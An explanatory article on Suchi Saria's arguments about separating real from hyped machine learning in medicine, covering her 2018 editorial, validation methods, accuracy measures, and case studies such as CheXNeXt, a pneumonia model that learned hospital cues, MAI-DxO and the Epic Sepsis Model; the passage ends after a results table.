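# Suchi Saria on separating real from hyped machine learning in medicine

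## The 2018 editorial and what Saria has argued since

In machine learning, a branch of artificial intelligence (AI), a program derives its rules from data rather than following rules written by experts, as earlier systems did. In medicine, the data are mostly scans and electronic health records, and the output is usually a prediction about one patient, such as whether a retina shows disease or an infection is about to become dangerous. Suchi Saria has worked on such predictions since her doctorate at Stanford. She is a professor at Johns Hopkins University in Baltimore, and she founded and runs Bayesian Health, a company that sells hospitals a warning system for sepsis and other conditions. Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection that damages the body's organs.

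In 2018 Saria, Atul Butte of the University of California, San Francisco, and Aziz Sheikh of the University of Edinburgh were guest editors of a *PLOS Medicine* special issue on machine learning. On 31 December they published *Better medicine through machine learning: What's real, and what's artificial?* (Saria, Butte and Sheikh, 2018), an account of the field for general readers. Saria has returned to the subtitle's question in lectures, interviews and joint reports up to 2026, asking for more evidence over time.

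### Kinds of study and measures of accuracy

In a retrospective study, researchers test a model on existing patient records, without affecting anyone's care. The easiest version is a held-out test, which uses records set aside from the same source as the training data. External validation is stricter because the patients come from a hospital or a period that supplied none of the training data. This matters because the data a model receives in use can differ from its training data, a problem called dataset shift.

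In a prospective study, researchers plan the study first and then follow patients over time, here usually while the model runs in a hospital. If they randomly assign the tool to patients, wards or hospitals, the study is a randomized trial. Randomization guards against confounding, which occurs when the compared groups also differ in something else that affects the outcome. For example, if nurses answer alerts faster on quiet days, patients whose alerts were answered quickly may do better only because the ward had more staff to spare.

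Sensitivity is the share of patients with the condition whom the model flags. Positive predictive value is the share of flagged patients who have the condition. If 25 of 1,000 patients have sepsis and a model flags 20 of them, its sensitivity is 80 percent. Suppose it also flags 5 percent of the other 975 patients, or about 49 people. Then only 20 of the 69 flagged patients have sepsis, a positive predictive value of 29 percent. With the same error rates but 250 sepsis patients among the 1,000, the positive predictive value would be 84 percent.

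The third measure, AUROC, is the probability that a model gives a higher score to a random patient with the condition than to a random patient without it. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. Because it compares one patient of each kind, it does not depend on how rare the condition is. The model in the example could have the same AUROC on both wards, even though a nurse would find it a nuisance on one and useful on the other.

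### The editorial's argument

Saria and colleagues begin by saying that advertising hyperbole has led to skepticism and misunderstanding about what machine learning can do. They name no company, but both news articles they cite are about IBM Watson, which IBM marketed as an aid to cancer care. A paragraph earlier, they list victory over the champions of the quiz show *Jeopardy!* among AI's real advances, and the winner of that match was also Watson. IBM had a real result on a quiz show and sold it as competence in cancer care.

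They see four uses as promising. The first is diagnosis from images, which they expect to change practice soonest. They cite work on eye scans and chest X-rays, and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had already approved one product that looks for diabetic eye disease. The second is predicting risk, such as the risk of surgical complications or of worsening short-sightedness in children. They expect this software to assist clinicians with their existing work, whereas they expect imaging software to automate some of that work. The third is discovering disease subtypes. Algorithms group patients by patterns in their data, without labels from a doctor, and have found groups in childhood asthma and allergy that the traditional symptom-based definitions do not include. The fourth is detecting medication errors. The software uses past records to estimate how probable a given drug and dose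 are for a given kind of patient, and raises an alert when an order seems very improbable.

This survey takes up roughly four fifths of the text, and its tone is optimistic. Saria and colleagues mostly describe what tools "can" do or have the potential to do, and the evidence behind the tools is mostly retrospective. In one sentence they go further, writing that the sepsis system at Johns Hopkins is "beginning to demonstrate benefit". That hospital warning system, called TREWS, grew out of the work of Saria's own group, which in 2015 had published TREWScore, a score for predicting septic shock, the most dangerous stage of sepsis. To support the claim, they cite the 2015 paper, a 2017 abstract on the score's performance in a community hospital, and a magazine article. The two scientific references cover how well the score predicts, which is a weaker result than benefit to patients.

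Saria and her coauthors devote the last section of the editorial to warnings. They write that "naive implementation" without careful validation can harm patients and the public, and give a hypothetical example in which a developer trains a model on past admissions to predict who will need emergency hospital care. Those admissions depended partly on free beds, the patient's insurance and what the hospital could bill for. A sick person sent home because the ward was full therefore appears in the data as someone who did not need admission. The model may still be good for planning how many beds a region needs. But a hospital that used it to decide about individuals could turn away people who need care, and the model could also reproduce any racial and sex biases in the original decisions. They call this mistake "irrational extrapolation", the assumption that a model trained on easily obtained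 data will act in each patient's best interest.

Their other worry is overfitting, in which a model learns associations peculiar to its training data. They recommend guarding against it by constructing training datasets carefully, using methods that rely on causal factors (they cite a paper Saria co-wrote), and externally validating each model several times. They write that these steps can give "some assurance" that a model is valid.

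That remedy works better for overfitting than for the admissions example. If other hospitals also ration beds by insurance, the flawed model will predict their admissions quite accurately and pass repeated external validation. The error is in the choice of what to predict, so more records with the same flaw will not expose it. Exposing it requires checking whether the patients the model would send home do well, which usually means following patients forward in time. Saria and colleagues come close to this when they call one model, for short-sightedness in children, ready for prospective studies of whether treatment can slow the condition, but they do not require a prospective study before a model is used.

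They finish with advice to clinicians, who should learn to understand, develop and use these methods and should not "unnecessarily fear" them.

### From accurate models to better care

On 7 November 2024 Saria lectured at the National Science Foundation (NSF), the US agency that had funded part of her research. Turning AI into everyday medical tools has been "significantly harder and slower than predicted", according to the abstract of NSF's *AI for augmenting clinical teams* (2024). Saria opened with two old articles that make the same point. The first, from 1970, forecast that advances in computing would transform medicine and the role of caregivers, and she told the audience that it read like something people would write today. The second, from 1994, was a report card that gave computer-assisted diagnosis a C. As a young researcher she found this troubling, because in thirty years people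 might look back on the current promises in the same way.

She expects a better result this time mainly because of electronic health records. Before about 2010, most American clinicians kept notes on paper or in local systems, so a model had little data to learn from and no system to run in. She also cited the 500 to 600 AI devices with FDA approval as a sign that ideas were reaching patient care, though that count measures products on the market. *AI, Health, and Health Care Today and Tomorrow* (Angus, Khera and colleagues, October 2025), which lists Saria among about fifty authors, put the number above 1,200 and noted that FDA clearance does not necessarily require proof of better patient outcomes.

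Saria's own early work included a good model that was hard to put into practice. In *Using AI to Help Doctors Save Lives* (2024), an interview on the podcast What's Your Problem, she described a score she helped develop at Stanford for premature babies. It used data the hospital already collected and predicted complications much better than the Apgar score, the five-item check that doctors give newborns. Journalists wrote about it, and Stanford featured it in fundraising for years. But there was no ready way to use it in practice because hospitals lacked the infrastructure, nobody knew how to win doctors' trust, and it was unclear who would pay.

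When a listener at the NSF lecture asked Saria which performance metrics she used, she replied that accuracy and AUROC are "lab metrics", worth reporting but not enough. Her group started from what doctors and existing tools already achieve and asked what would improve on that. Earlier detection in the right patients might, and so might fewer false alarms, because each one interrupts somebody's work. The group then turned those aims into targets for the model. But sepsis has no clean gold standard to score a model against, so in the end they had to run the system in hospitals and see what happened.

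In the editorial, the trouble came from advertisers and careless implementers, but in these later talks Saria also criticizes researchers. She told What's Your Problem that engineers often claim their system knows better than doctors, but that the claims are "mostly not good" when one looks at their evaluations, because the engineers understand little about medical practice. She also told the NSF audience that computer science rewards professors for conference papers, and that weak evaluations there can persuade a field that something works when it does not.

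The joint reports are more specific about the missing evidence. In *Deploying Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Settings*, a chapter in a National Academy of Medicine book, Fihn, Saria and colleagues (2022) found "sparse evidence" that AI tools improve care or outcomes once hospitals deploy them. Citing work from 2018 and 2019, they wrote that there was a large literature on building and validating risk models but little data on using them successfully. They asked that tools be tested, recalibrated and revalidated when a hospital introduces them and periodically afterward, whether or not a regulator requires it.

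Angus and colleagues went further, explaining that a tool's retrospective accuracy does not necessarily indicate how it will influence decisions about care. They described three layers of understanding. The innermost is the mathematics of the model, which may be too complex to interpret. The middle layer is an understanding of how the model behaves across many inputs, which researchers usually build from existing data. The outer layer is a prospective evaluation of the tool as an intervention, including the screen that clinicians see and the training they receive. The same sepsis alert software may work in an emergency department and fail on a ward.

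Angus and colleagues call the randomized trial the standard design for showing cause and effect, and note that few AI tools have had one. But they doubt that such trials, as researchers now run them, can be the default, because each tool might need several to cover its reasonable uses, and developers produce tools faster than anyone can test them. They look instead to cheaper designs, including trials that run inside the electronic record and careful comparisons without randomization. They also hold that nobody can fully understand a tool's effects until it is in use, so it will be used in some patients' care before the best evidence exists. A hospital that accepts this has to collect that evidence itself while using the tool, or join others that do.

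By August 2026 the strict view had become Saria's starting position. NEJM AI (2026), summarizing a podcast interview with her in its own words, reported her view that a strong retrospective model is only the starting point, and that prospective validation is among the things that decide whether clinical AI reaches patients. This is a stricter standard than the 2018 editorial's. The most that Saria and her co-editors asked of every model then was several external validations, which can all be retrospective studies.

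### Clinicians' use and monitoring after launch

The 2018 editorial discusses uptake in one sentence, calling the adoption of risk-prediction tools in clinics "a key question". Adoption became one of Saria's main subjects after a few years of deployment. She told What's Your Problem that when her group first installed its sepsis system, only the two or three clinicians working on the project used it. Others objected that they already had more alerts than they could investigate. Responding to an alert from her system took about a minute and a half, which the group later cut to about three seconds. Saria said she had thought of the problem as one of mathematics and data, and came to see it as one of trust.

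The value of an accurate model depends on how often clinicians act on its alerts. In the NSF lecture, Saria roughly estimated that they act on about 10 percent of ordinary alerts in electronic records. At that rate, if a model correctly flags 20 of 25 patients with sepsis, as in the earlier example, clinicians would respond to only two of them. Raising the model's AUROC would not fix this. A high response rate doesn't prove that a tool helps patients either, because clinicians can also follow bad advice. When asked about the most important danger to patients, Saria named over-reliance on AI when it is wrong. A study of a system in use therefore has to report both how often clinicians responded to alerts and what they did when the alerts were wrong.

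The editorial's checks all come before a tool goes into use. Saria now also calls for monitoring after launch, arguing that a model can lose accuracy as patients and medical practice change, so hospitals need systems that detect the change and correct for it. a16z, a venture capital firm that has invested in Bayesian Health, summarized a 2023 conversation in which she called for continuous monitoring and oversight to build trust.

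Angus and colleagues found that the monitoring standards others have proposed cover safety and compliance with procedure, but none covers whether patients continue to do better. The unstated assumption is that a tool that once helped will keep helping as long as it stays safe. Few hospitals could check whether a tool still helps. The report quotes Robert Califf, a former head of the FDA, who did not believe that a single US health system could validate an AI algorithm in clinical use.

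### Advice to hospitals, and who pays

In September 2023 Saria gave a talk at a health conference in Chicago on mistakes that hospitals make with AI. MedCity News' *7 AI Pitfalls That Hospitals Should Avoid* lists them:

- letting Big Tech marketing dictate strategy;
- assuming that AI is not ready for use at scale;
- doing everything alone;
- confusing AI with automation software;
- waiting for the perfect plan;
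- investing too little in learning by doing;
- separating clinical from administrative uses.

The first item repeats the editorial's complaint about hype, but addresses it to buyers. Saria said that many hospitals had believed vendors' deceptive accounts of what their products can do. Under the third item, she discussed Watson again. She said it had impressive technology but very little experience of health care, and that its partnerships with leading cancer centers made no progress because the two sides were too far apart.

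In the second and fifth items, by contrast, Saria encourages adoption. "AI done right is ready for primetime", she told MedCity News, and hospitals that wait for the ideal moment will make no progress. By "done right" she means that developers understand the problem deeply and know where the tool adds value, design it accordingly, and have ways to measure performance, safety and bias. A developer could meet all of those conditions without showing that patients did better, so this standard is looser than the one in the reports she co-wrote. Hospitals can still follow it sensibly by starting small and measuring how the tool performs.

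Saria has a commercial interest in both halves of this advice, because a company with a product to sell loses sales when hospitals wait and gains an advantage when they demand evidence that its rivals lack. In the What's Your Problem interview, she agreed that the years of development behind her system, and the FDA approval she was then seeking, would be hurdles for competitors. Since her interests would lead her to urge both strictness and speed, they are a poor guide to which is right.

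Payment is not part of the editorial's argument. Saria now treats it as a condition of use, because hospitals work on margins of 1 or 2 percent and have to justify even a tool that improves care. Angus and colleagues report that insurers pay nothing for most uses of AI and less than the full cost of the rest. They also warn that the market may reward tools that raise a hospital's income while the quality of care falls. Fihn and colleagues had thought that a 2018 proposal by Medicare, the US public insurer for older people, might lead it to cover clinical AI. They expected coverage to speed up uptake greatly, but only for tools with more than a minor or incidental benefit to patients.

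The seventh pitfall has since become her most distinctive complaint. Big Tech firms tell hospitals to begin with administrative tasks because the risk is lower. Citing an executive at UnitedHealth Group, Saria replied that administration is only about 10 percent of costs. That figure limits what administrative software can save, but it does not show that clinical software can reduce the other 90 percent. Her complaint is also in tension with the chapter she co-wrote, where Fihn and colleagues judged that back-office work would probably be easier for AI in the near term because the tasks are simpler, the risk is usually lower and the training data are easier to get.

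She was still making the case in the summer of 2026, arguing in an interview summarized in Audible's *Clinical AI Comes of Age* that the greatest opportunity lies in helping clinicians make decisions at the point of care. She complained to NEJM AI that tools increasingly prepare visits, transcribe conversations and support billing, while comparatively few help clinicians care for patients. Adoption figures from Angus and colleagues support her description. Hospitals are quickly buying scheduling, billing and note-taking software, but they have been slow to take up clinical AI outside medical imaging and the tools already built into record systems. Angus and colleagues say the most likely reason is that the health systems that would have to buy these tools do not believe they offer enough value.

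## Accuracy on stored patient records

Saria and colleagues took three of the editorial's main examples from retrospective studies in the special issue they edited: a model that detects disease in chest X-rays, one that predicts surgical complications, and one that predicts severe short-sightedness in children. All three papers appeared in November 2018, but the problems with their scores apply equally to newer models.

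### Three tools from 2018

Rajpurkar, Irvin and colleagues (2018), in *Deep learning for chest radiograph diagnosis*, built CheXNeXt, a model for detecting 14 conditions in frontal chest X-rays. They set aside 420 X-rays from a public collection of 112,120 to test it. Nine radiologists, three of them still in training, labeled the same 420 images, and the majority vote of three chest specialists served as the correct answer. By AUROC, the model did better than the radiologists on atelectasis (a partial collapse of the lung), worse on three conditions (enlarged heart, emphysema and hiatal hernia), and showed no statistically significant difference on the other ten. The model took 1.5 minutes to process the whole set, compared with an average of 240 minutes for the radiologists.

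A finding of "no significant difference" doesn't show that the model and the radiologists were equally accurate. On fibrosis, or scarring of the lung, the model scored 0.806 and the radiologists 0.897, with a margin of error that put the model anywhere from 0.198 behind them to 0.016 ahead. The study was too small to tell whether the model matched the radiologists or did much worse. The time comparison also doesn't reflect how radiologists normally work. They spent about 34 seconds per image marking 14 conditions, without the patient's history, earlier scans or a side view. A hospital saves those four hours only if no radiologist checks the model's answers.

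The surgical model, Pythia, used records from Duke University's hospitals. Corey, Kashyap and colleagues trained it on 88,255 procedures and tested it on the next 11,500 (*Development and validation of machine learning models to identify high-risk surgical patients*, 2018). Testing on later patients counts as external validation, though these patients came from the same hospitals. The model flagged 77.5 percent of the patients who had a complication within 30 days, and 36 percent of those it flagged had one. The editorial gives slightly lower figures, 75 and 35 percent.

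Corey and colleagues also compared Pythia with existing practice. Among patients over 65, Pythia flagged 1,933 people and the criteria Duke's clinicians had been using flagged 3,102, yet Pythia caught a slightly larger share of the complications (77 percent against 73). The editorial omits this result and cites a weaker one, a comparison with a national risk calculator on 75 patients. Twelve of those patients had died. Pythia flagged 11 of them and the calculator flagged 9, so the difference in sensitivity is due to two patients.

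The short-sightedness model was tested the most widely. Lin, Long and colleagues (2018), in *Prediction of myopia development among Chinese school-aged children using refraction data*, used the records of 129,242 young people from eight eye centers in southern China. The model uses age, current eyesight and the yearly rate of change. They trained it at the largest center and tested it at the other seven, and then on two groups of children from the general population. For predicting high myopia at age 18 (a prescription of −6 dioptres or stronger), the AUROC was 0.985 one year ahead and 0.801 eight years ahead. The one-year figure is impressive but not much use, because a 17-year-old's prescription is already a good guide to their prescription at 18, and treatment has to start earlier.

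The editorial calls the eight-year predictions clinically acceptable, using Lin and colleagues' limit of 0.75 dioptres for the average error. Three of the outside centers had enough follow-up to test these predictions, and at two of them the average error was above the limit, at 0.82 and 0.88 dioptres.

None of the three papers reports a tool changing anyone's care. By late 2018 the Duke group had turned Pythia into a web calculator with nine fields and was planning a pilot and a link to the hospital's record system. The group left its effect on patients to later work. Rajpurkar and colleagues wanted prospective tests in clinics before anyone relied on CheXNeXt. Other researchers have since used its published scores as a benchmark. *AI-Driven Thoracic X-ray Diagnostics* (2024) compared two other networks with them, and both scored lower on atelectasis. Work on predicting short-sightedness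 has also continued, with another group's models in Zhao, Yu and colleagues (2024), *Development and validation of predictive models for myopia onset and progression*. This later research is not evidence that clinics use the original tools.

### False alarms when a condition is rare

Pythia's figures for surgical complications in the editorial are respectable. Of 1,000 patients, 160 have a complication, and a sensitivity of 0.75 means that 120 of them are flagged. If those 120 make up 35 percent of all flags, there are about 343 flags, of which 223 are false alarms. The other 840 patients have no complication, so the false-alarm rate is about 26.5 percent.

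Suppose a model with the same sensitivity and false-alarm rate is used to detect something rarer. The table uses an assumed rate of 3 percent for sepsis in hospital, and then 1.3 percent, the share of procedures in the Duke data that were followed by sepsis.

| Per 1,000 patients | 16% have the condition | 3% have it | 1.3% have it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with the condition | 160 | 30 | 13 |
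| Correct flags | 120 | 22 or 23 | about 10 |
| False alarms | 223 | about 258 | about 262 |
| All flags | 343 | about 280 | about 272 |
| Positive predictive value | 35% | about 8% | under 4% |

The last two columns are illustrative, because Corey and colleagues did not set this threshold for sepsis. A developer would normally choose a higher one for a rare condition, accepting more missed cases in return for fewer false alarms. The comparison is still plausible, because Pythia included a separate sepsis model with an AUROC of 0.835, practically the same as the 0.836 for complications of any kind. Someone who read only those two numbers would think the models equally useful.

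How many false alarms are acceptable depends on what happens after a flag. At Duke, a flag meant extra evaluation before surgery, and the clinicians said they could comfortably do that for 35 percent of patients, so they chose a threshold that flags roughly twice as many people as have complications. On a ward where each flag calls a nurse to a bedside, 280 flags for 22 or 23 real cases would be much harder to accept.

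This problem is hard to see in CheXNeXt's test. Rajpurkar and colleagues chose the 420 images so that, by the collection's original labels, each condition appeared in at least 50 of them, or about 12 percent. That is a sensible way to measure AUROC, but the model would have a lower positive predictive value in a clinic where the condition is much rarer.

### Records of past decisions

If a hospital knows the false-alarm rate, it can calculate the predictive value for its own patients. But it can't make a similar correction to the editorial's hypothetical model of emergency admissions, because that model learns to predict which patients hospitals admitted rather than which patients needed admission.

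Suppose that 1,000 people come to an emergency department and 100 of them need a bed. The hospital admits 80 of the 100 and sends the other 20 home because the ward is full or their insurance will not pay. A model that reproduces these decisions perfectly has a sensitivity of 100 percent on the stored records, although it misses a fifth of the people who needed admission. A model that correctly identified all 100 would score worse, because the 20 extra patients were never admitted and so count as false alarms, and a developer who relied on the test results would choose the wrong model. Saria and colleagues want developers to avoid such "irrational extrapolation" from convenient data until algorithms can correct for the biases and can reason from clinical data about how severe a disease is and how it will progress.

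The real tools have milder versions of the same problem. CheXNeXt produced heat maps that mark the parts of an image that contributed most to its answer. In one published example, it correctly reported a pneumothorax, in which air around the lung makes it collapse, but the heat map centered on the chest tube a doctor had inserted to treat it. A model that relies on tubes would do well on stored X-rays of patients already in treatment but could miss a pneumothorax in an untreated patient, who needs the diagnosis most. One image does not show how often this happened, and the held-out test could not show it either, because a right answer counts the same whatever the model based it on.

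The right answers in that test also came only from images. The three specialists had no CT scans, laboratory results or tissue samples to check their readings against, so a high score means the model agreed with specialists who looked at the same image. This agreement is useful, especially where no specialist is available, but it does not show that the model finds the disease.

The other two studies relied on patients whose data were easy to obtain. Corey and colleagues left out nearly a third of the 145,604 procedures in their database because the records were incomplete, most often missing a medication list. A tool in daily use will also be used on such patients, and the reported accuracy does not cover them. Lin and colleagues included only children with at least three visits, a year or more apart, and most of those children were patients at eye centers. For predictions up to three years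 ahead, the AUROC was between 0.874 and 0.976 at the seven outside centers, but between 0.784 and 0.869 in one of the groups from the general population. Children in those groups were younger on average and mostly not yet short-sighted, which may explain part of the drop, but a screening program would be meant for such children.

### Simulated cases in 2026

Eight years later, developers were testing far more general systems, and some of their testing methods had also improved. In October 2026, Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* announced a study in the journal *Science* of MAI-DxO, a system in which a language model simulates a panel of doctors. For example, one member ranks the likely diagnoses, another argues against the leading diagnosis, and a third objects to expensive tests that would add little information.

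*Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the paper, describes how the researchers turned 304 difficult cases published in the *New England Journal of Medicine* since 2017 into exercises. The doctor or AI system starts with two or three sentences about the patient, then asks questions and orders tests until ready to commit to one diagnosis. One language model holds the full case file and reveals only what the doctor or system asks for. Another compares the final diagnosis with the published one, and a separate program adds up the cost of the tests.

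The AI system was right in 83 percent of these cases. Physicians who could use textbooks and the internet were right in 36 percent, and physicians without references in 22 percent, according to 박 (2026), in *의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개*, a report for the Korean news site iNews24. On a second set of cases, from emergency admissions in the US, the AI scored 80 percent and the physicians 47 percent.

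This is strong evidence of diagnostic ability, of a kind the 2018 studies could not supply. CheXNeXt received an image and a fixed list of 14 conditions, whereas MAI-DxO had to work out what it needed to know, and had to decide when to stop because every test added to the bill. The Express Tribune's *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose 'sequentially' like a doctor* (2026) reports that its work-ups cost less than the physicians' did. Nori and colleagues also guarded against inflated results. They kept the 56 most recent cases out of development, partly because many had appeared after the underlying models' training ended, so the models could not have memorized those answers. Doctors who reviewed 508 replies from the model holding the case file found none that gave away the diagnosis. When doctors regraded 112 diagnoses, they disagreed with the grading model on five, and in four of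 those it had been too strict.

The comparison with people is less secure. Physicians' scores differed by 14 points depending on whether they could look things up, so the gap depends a good deal on the conditions. 박 also relays an objection from the news site TechCrunch that the physicians in the study were internists and generalists, whereas in a real hospital specialists or teams handle cases this hard. The result supports the claim that the system is better than generalists at such cases, but leaves open how it compares with a team of specialists.

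A simulation also removes much of what makes diagnosis difficult. The model holding the case file answers in tidy clinical language, while a patient may be confused, forget a symptom or describe it badly. When someone orders a test that the published case does not mention, the model invents a realistic result that fits the rest of the case. Nori and colleagues had good reason to do this, because the earlier reply, "Not Available", had hinted to players that they were on the wrong track. But results made to fit the case will rarely mislead, as real tests sometimes do.

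Every published case also has a diagnosis that somebody thought worth writing up. The score therefore resembles sensitivity, and no matching figure shows how often the system would wrongly diagnose a serious disease in someone with a passing virus. The emergency cases are closer to ordinary practice. *SDBench*, the benchmark's web page by Nori, Daswani and colleagues, describes them as drawn from hospital records and similar in form to discharge summaries. But they come from a database of admissions, so they leave out people whom doctors sent home. No patient in either set received treatment on the system's advice, so the study could not measure effects on health.

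In April 2026, another study in *Science*, led by Arjun Manrai of Harvard, found that a language model outperformed physicians on a range of clinical reasoning tasks, including decisions based on real emergency department data. Harvard Medical School's *AI and the Future of Medicine* presents the result as a case for prospective trials in real care. Microsoft is also working with Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, where a study with real patients has begun, according to 박. The Express Tribune reports that the researchers will next test how well the tool can triage people in emergency waiting rooms, where rare diseases are a small part of the work.

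## Tests at other hospitals

A model can pass a held-out test by relying on something peculiar to the hospital that supplied its data, because the test patients come from the same hospital. Saria and colleagues warn about this kind of overfitting in the editorial and cite one study of chest X-rays.

### A pneumonia model that recognized hospitals

For that study, *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) collected 158,323 X-rays from three American sources: the 112,120 in the public National Institutes of Health (NIH) collection that CheXNeXt also used, 42,396 from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, and 3,807 from a network in Indiana. They rebuilt CheXNet, the forerunner of CheXNeXt, and trained one version on NIH images, one on Mount Sinai images, and one on both. They then tested each version on new patients.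 None of these versions was trained on Indiana images, so those images were an outside test for all three. The table gives the AUROC for pneumonia.

| Training images | New patients from the training source | The other large hospital | Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.802 | 0.717 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.931 | – | 0.815 |

The combined model's AUROC of 0.931 is misleading. The same model scored 0.805 on Mount Sinai patients alone and 0.733 on NIH patients alone. The combined score was higher because pneumonia was much more common in the Mount Sinai X-rays. By the researchers' labels, 34.2 percent of them showed it, compared with 1.2 percent of the NIH ones. In the pairs of patients that AUROC compares, the one with pneumonia therefore usually came from Mount Sinai and the one without it from NIH, so a model that recognizes the hospital can rank most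 pairs correctly without examining the lungs. Zech and colleagues checked this by ignoring the images and ranking patients only by their hospital's pneumonia rate. This scored 0.861, higher than either single-hospital model scored on its own hospital's patients.

A network the researchers trained to tell the hospitals apart correctly identified the source of 99.95 percent of the NIH images and 99.98 percent of the Mount Sinai ones. One clue was the metal token that technicians place in the corner of the picture to mark left or right. Cropping out the token would probably not have prevented this, because when the researchers divided NIH images into 49 regions, an average of 36 were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95 percent certainty.

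This shows that the pneumonia model could have used the hospital as a clue, and a further experiment is good evidence that it did. Zech and colleagues built training sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital, with an overall pneumonia rate of 5 percent, and varied only how the cases were split between the hospitals. With equal rates at both hospitals, the model scored 0.739 on new patients from those hospitals and 0.732 at Indiana. With nearly all the cases at Mount Sinai, it scored 0.899 on new patients from the two hospitals but only 0.641 at Indiana, so a developer who saw only the internal scores would have picked the model that did worse at Indiana.

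Only 39 of the Indiana X-rays showed pneumonia, so the figures there are imprecise, and the drop for the two single-hospital models was within the margin of error. Mount Sinai's labels were looser than the others because they counted pneumonia that a radiologist had mentioned only as a possibility. The combined model had the highest score at Indiana too, so pooling the data may have helped somewhat. But its internal score was a poor predictor of its performance elsewhere. At a threshold meant to catch 95 percent of pneumonia cases, it wrongly flagged 29 percent of X-rays without pneumonia in the internal test and 77 percent at Indiana.

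Zech and colleagues say that this failure is distinct from overfitting in the statistical sense. An overfitted model in that sense has learned chance details of individual training records, so it also does badly on held-out records from the same source, which developers routinely catch. The pneumonia models did well on held-out records, and the problem appeared only at other hospitals. The editorial uses "overfitting" broadly enough to cover both problems, but only external validation can reveal the one found in the study it cites.

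External validation can miss a flaw that exists at every hospital, as in the editorial's admissions example. Hospitals use portable scanners for patients too ill to go to the radiology department, and a model that treats a portable X-ray as a sign of pneumonia might score well everywhere while giving doctors little information about the lungs. Building a separate model for each hospital does not solve the problem either. Within Mount Sinai, a network could distinguish ward patients from emergency patients with 100 percent accuracy, and the two groups had different pneumonia rates. The departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and the emergency department's images had inverted colors. The researchers noticed this only when they looked through the images themselves.

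### Changes in practice and in patients

Data can also change within one hospital after a model goes into use. In the NSF lecture, Saria gave the example of a Medicare policy from around 2016 that aimed to improve sepsis care by requiring hospitals to show they were watching for the condition, including through certain tests. Doctors then ordered those tests more often and at different times, so a model that used them as inputs became unreliable.

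Suppose that before such a policy, doctors order a lactate test, a common blood test for suspected sepsis, for 100 of 1,000 patients, and 30 of those 100 have sepsis. A model can learn to associate the order itself with a 30 percent risk. If doctors later order the test for 300 patients and 36 have sepsis, the risk among tested patients is only 12 percent. The model now overestimates the risk for everyone tested, even though the patients and the disease are the same.

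Her other example was Covid-19. Many hospitals used a sepsis algorithm whose warning signs were also common in Covid patients, and it "started firing all over the place". Saria did not name the algorithm, but Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, measured a similar surge in alerts from the Epic Sepsis Model, which Epic Systems supplies with its electronic record software. They compared the third week before each health system's first Covid case with the third week after it. The share of patients who set off an alert each day rose from 9 to 21 percent. The number of alerts rose by 43 percent even though the hospitals had 35 percent fewer patients. The University of Michigan switched the alerts off in April 2020 after nurses reported getting too many.

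The study is firm evidence of a heavier workload but not of a less accurate model, because it did not measure accuracy. Hospitals had canceled elective surgery, so the remaining patients were sicker on average, and some of the extra alerts may have been correct.

Saria's group works on preventing such failures before a model goes into use and on detecting and correcting them afterward. A common way to prevent them is to train on data from many hospitals, in the hope that the model keeps only the patterns they share. She objects that collecting such data is expensive in medicine and that success depends on having captured enough variety. Her group's alternative starts from a causal graph, a diagram of which variables influence which. Researchers learn part of the graph from data, add their medical knowledge, and mark the links they do not want the model to rely on. The method then stops the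 model from learning those links but keeps the variables. For example, a model might use the result of a lactate test without treating the decision to order it as a sign of illness. Saria says that the method works with any type of model and guarantees stable predictions under the specified changes whenever the data make that possible. However, somebody has to specify the unstable links, and the guarantee covers only those. Few developers in 2018 would have listed a new virus, and the Mount Sinai researchers could not have listed the inverted images before they found them.

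### The Epic Sepsis Model

The best-known external validation of a medical prediction model is of Epic's sepsis model, a rival to Saria's system. Epic developed the model on 405,000 patient encounters, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested it on 38,455 hospitalizations at the University of Michigan, where Epic had not trained it. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of them, and the model's AUROC was 0.63, well below what Epic had reported.

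At the threshold Michigan used, the model flagged 6,971 hospitalizations, or 18 percent. It caught 843 sepsis cases and missed 1,709, a sensitivity of 33 percent. Its positive predictive value was 12 percent. Michigan's doctors were already treating many of the patients it caught. Only 183 sepsis patients, 7 percent of the total, both set off an alert and had not received timely antibiotics, and these are the patients an alert could most plausibly have helped.

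Epic disputed the conclusions. According to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*, the company replied that Michigan had set a low threshold, which produces more false alarms, and that a study of 11,500 patients at Prisma Health in South Carolina had linked the model to a 4 percent reduction in sepsis deaths. Epic also said that a higher threshold would suit attending physicians and nurses, in a statement quoted in Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*.

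The point about the threshold is weak. Michigan sent alerts at a score of 6, within the range of 5 to 8 that Epic recommended. A higher threshold would reduce false alarms, but it would also raise the share of missed cases above 67 percent, and it would not change the AUROC, which does not depend on a threshold. The Prisma result is about deaths rather than accuracy, so it does not contradict the Michigan figures.

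The two sides also disagreed about what counts as sepsis. *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, from the University of Michigan's health policy institute (IHPI), quotes a researcher who said that Epic's analysis was not wrong but relied on billing codes, which are an imprecise record of when sepsis begins. Saria made the same complaint about billing codes in the NSF lecture. Part of the gap between Epic's score and Michigan's may therefore come from different definitions of sepsis rather than from using the tool at a new hospital.

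*Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024) then examined how much the model added to what doctors already suspected. The Epic model used antibiotics as an input, so its score could rise because a doctor had started treatment. The researchers used 77,582 Michigan hospitalizations from 2018 to 2020, a period that includes the earlier study's, and evaluated the model three times, each with a different cutoff for which predictions to include. The strictest cutoff excluded every prediction made after the first order for antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test.

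| Predictions counted | AUROC | Sensitivity | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Before the patient met the sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Before any sign of treatment | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

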